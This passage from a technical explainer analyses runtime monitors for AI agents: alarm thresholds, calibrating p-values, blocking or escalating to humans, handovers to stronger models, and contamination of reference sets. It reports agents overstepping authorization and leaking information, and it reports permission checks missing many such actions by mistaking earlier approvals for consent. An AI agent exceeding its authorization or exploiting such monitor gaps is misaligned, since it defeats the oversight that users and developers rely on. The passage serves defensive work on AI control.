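| Ask after an alarm | 10,089 | 10 | $0.7 million |
| Ask after an alarm, careless administrator | 10,089 | 88 | $4.6 million |

The monitor saves 4.3 million dollars with an attentive administrator and about 0.4 million with a careless one. To allow for careless answers, developers can divide the 0.04% threshold for asking the administrator by the share of unwarranted actions that the administrator catches. If the administrator catches 13.6% of them, the threshold rises to 0.29%. If the administrator catches only 5%, the rate in Anthropic's test after 50 or more prompts, the threshold rises to 0.8% and the alarm is barely worth raising.

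The harm also varies between actions. With a probability of 0.9%, asking a question is worth 20 dollars only if the possible harm exceeds about 2,240 dollars. An alarm about a production volume should therefore prompt a question, while one about renaming a test disk might only go into a log.

Intervening can do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated this for two robot models on the LIBERO-Plus tasks. Given how many failures the detectors caught and how early, intervening was worthwhile only if false alarms affected no more than 1.01% of successful attempts for one model and 0.45% for the other. The actual rates were 7.25% and 7.04%, so using either detector was worse than using none. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have been worth using only if false alarms affected no more than about 2% to 3% of successful attempts. However, a robot failure in a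 simulator does little harm compared with an interruption, whereas losing a database may be thousands of times worse than being asked a question.

### From a p-value to a probability

The rule depends on the probability that an action is unwarranted, which a p-value alone can't give. A p-value reflects f, the false-alarm rate, but not π, the fraction of actions that are unwarranted, or r, the fraction of unwarranted actions that are flagged. In the example, actions with a p-value of 0.01 or less have a 0.9% chance of being unwarranted. If 1 action in 100 were unwarranted instead of 1 in 10,000, the chance would be 48%. If the rate were still 1 in 10,000 but unwarranted actions had the same distribution of scores as warranted ones, the chance would be 0.01%. An action could have the same p-value in all three cases.

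To convert p-values into probabilities, developers need labelled actions from the agent's real work, including actions that raised no alarm. They can group these into bands by p-value and calculate the share of unwarranted actions in each band. Unwarranted actions are rare, so a random sample of 10,000 actions would contain about one. Labelling many actions with low p-values and a smaller share of the rest is more efficient. Among 2,000 alarms, about 18 should be unwarranted, which is enough for a rough estimate.

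Developers also need to check the actions that raised no alarm. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.04% of these are unwarranted, they have to label about 7,500 randomly chosen ones and find none that are unwarranted. The estimates hold only while the agent's work stays similar, and they may differ between kinds of action.

Developers can also use a test set with an artificial share of unwarranted actions if they correct for it. If half the test actions are unwarranted, the odds that an alarm is correct are 90 to 1. In real work, the odds that an action is unwarranted are 1 to 9,999 before the alarm. Multiplying them by 90 gives about 1 to 111, so again about 1 alarm in 112 is correct. This correction assumes that the test actions resemble real ones, which is doubtful if a tester invented them.

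### Refusing or asking a person

The simplest response to an alarm is to block the action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a separate language model checks risky tool calls. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic explains that a blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. A false alarm therefore usually leads to a single retry, which is much less disruptive than stopping the job.

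This check uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to judge directly whether the user authorized the action. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested the same check on 253 actions in tasks with unclear scope or risk. It missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and blocked 20% of those it should have allowed. Some of the misses were file edits, which the check doesn't examine. The gap between 17% and 81% shows how much a miss rate depends on the test cases, and a support monitor's rate could vary as widely.

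An agent can also stop on its own. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, instructed 12 language models to quit a task when they lacked confidence. In tests with simulated tools, this instruction raised the models' average safety by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03.

If an alarm stops the whole agent, its threshold should limit how many whole jobs are halted by mistake, but such a threshold misses more unwarranted actions. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a classifier that uses a model's activations to detect when an agent is about to leak information. When the threshold was set to halt at most 1 in 20 of the runs in which the agent refused to leak, the classifier caught only 26% of leaking runs by the first leak.

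Asking a person makes sense when that person knows something the agent doesn't, such as whether the finance department still needs the archive. Plaut and colleagues proved that asking can be enough, but their proof assumes a mentor who answers well. An automated check may do better than a person on routine commands. Anthropic reports that in the test where people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The monitor should therefore ask a person only about actions where the answer depends on that person's knowledge or authority.

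### Handing over to a stronger model or a backup controller

In *ReDAct*, a small language model proposes an action. If its uncertainty about the text of that action exceeds a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and decides instead. Piatrashyn and colleagues used 100 calibration runs to set the threshold so that the large model would take over about five times per run.

Of 400 household tasks, the small model Qwen3-80B completed 68.3% and GPT-5.2 completed 78.3%. Together they completed 80.8%, with GPT-5.2 deciding about 15% of the steps. Using both cost about $16, compared with $9 for the small model alone and $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. In a grid-world game, using both models raised the success rate from 85.5% to 95.0%, but GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%.

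Much of the gain came from using the better model more often. Handing steps to that model at random gave success rates of 77.0% on the household tasks and 93.0% in the game. Any test of a monitor that hands over decisions should include a comparison with random handovers, because otherwise gains from the second model's ability would be attributed to the monitor.

In the household tasks, most handovers came after the small model had already got into difficulty, which may be too late if an earlier step was irreversible. *ReDAct* also accepts whatever the large model decides. A stronger model may notice a failed copy that the small one missed, but it can't authorize deleting a client's volume, and it may lack the same facts the small one lacked.

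A backup controller can take over when no person or model could respond to an alarm in time. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* describes one for a particle accelerator. A learned policy normally sets the strengths of 22 magnets. A second network compresses each beam profile, a set of 16,000 measurements, into three numbers. If their Mahalanobis distance from those of normal profiles exceeds a threshold, control passes to a slower method called extremum seeking. This method keeps adjusting the magnets to improve measured beam quality and does not depend on the learned policy's training.

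To test the signal, the researchers simulated a magnet drifting up to one metre along the beamline. Most normal profiles had distances of roughly 2 to 4, and those from the largest drifts had distances of about 5 to 6. The distance therefore responds to the drift. The researchers left tests of the complete system to future work, so it is unknown whether switching improves the beam or how often the system would switch unnecessarily.

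The storage agent's backup could be a fixed script that disconnects a volume and keeps it for 48 hours before deleting it. If a wrong deletion then costs 500 dollars in downtime instead of 50,000, the agent should ask only when the probability that the deletion is wrong exceeds 4%, so an alarm with a probability of 0.9% would no longer justify a question. Making an action reversible can help more than improving the monitor, and it also protects against unwarranted actions that raise no alarm.

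### Adding approved cases to the reference set

Once an administrator has approved an action, the developers can add it to the reference set so that similar actions stop raising alarms. This is useful when the agent's work has changed, but it also adds every action the administrator approved by mistake.

In the example with a million actions, suppose the administrator approves all 9,999 warranted actions that raised an alarm and catches only 13.6% of the 90 unwarranted ones. The other 78 enter the reference set. They make up 0.8% of the new examples, although only 0.01% of the agent's actions were unwarranted. Each also has a large effect because the reference set has few examples near it.

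Guérin and colleagues found that removing mistakes from a reference set can help. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but a plot of its internal states showed that many of these were outliers that stretched the region the monitor treated as normal. With such images left out, a simple form of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average, up from 75%, and the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at 68%. Doing the same for an agent requires someone to find out which approvals were wrong.

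A correct approval can also mislead the monitor if it applied only once. Anthropic found that its check sometimes treated the earlier approval of a similar action as consent for a new one. A reference set can cause the same error, since a court order that justified erasing one disk doesn't justify erasing another. Such cases should be left out of the set, or the monitor should match them only to actions under the same order.

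Developers can keep new approvals in a separate list until a second person has checked them against the original request. They should also recompute the calibration scores with fresh decisions after each update. The test cases must never enter the reference set. By running the same test before and after an update, developers can see whether the monitor now raises fewer false alarms or misses unwarranted actions it used to flag. If they record who approved each example and why, they can remove any example that was wrongly approved and recheck the actions it helped to support.
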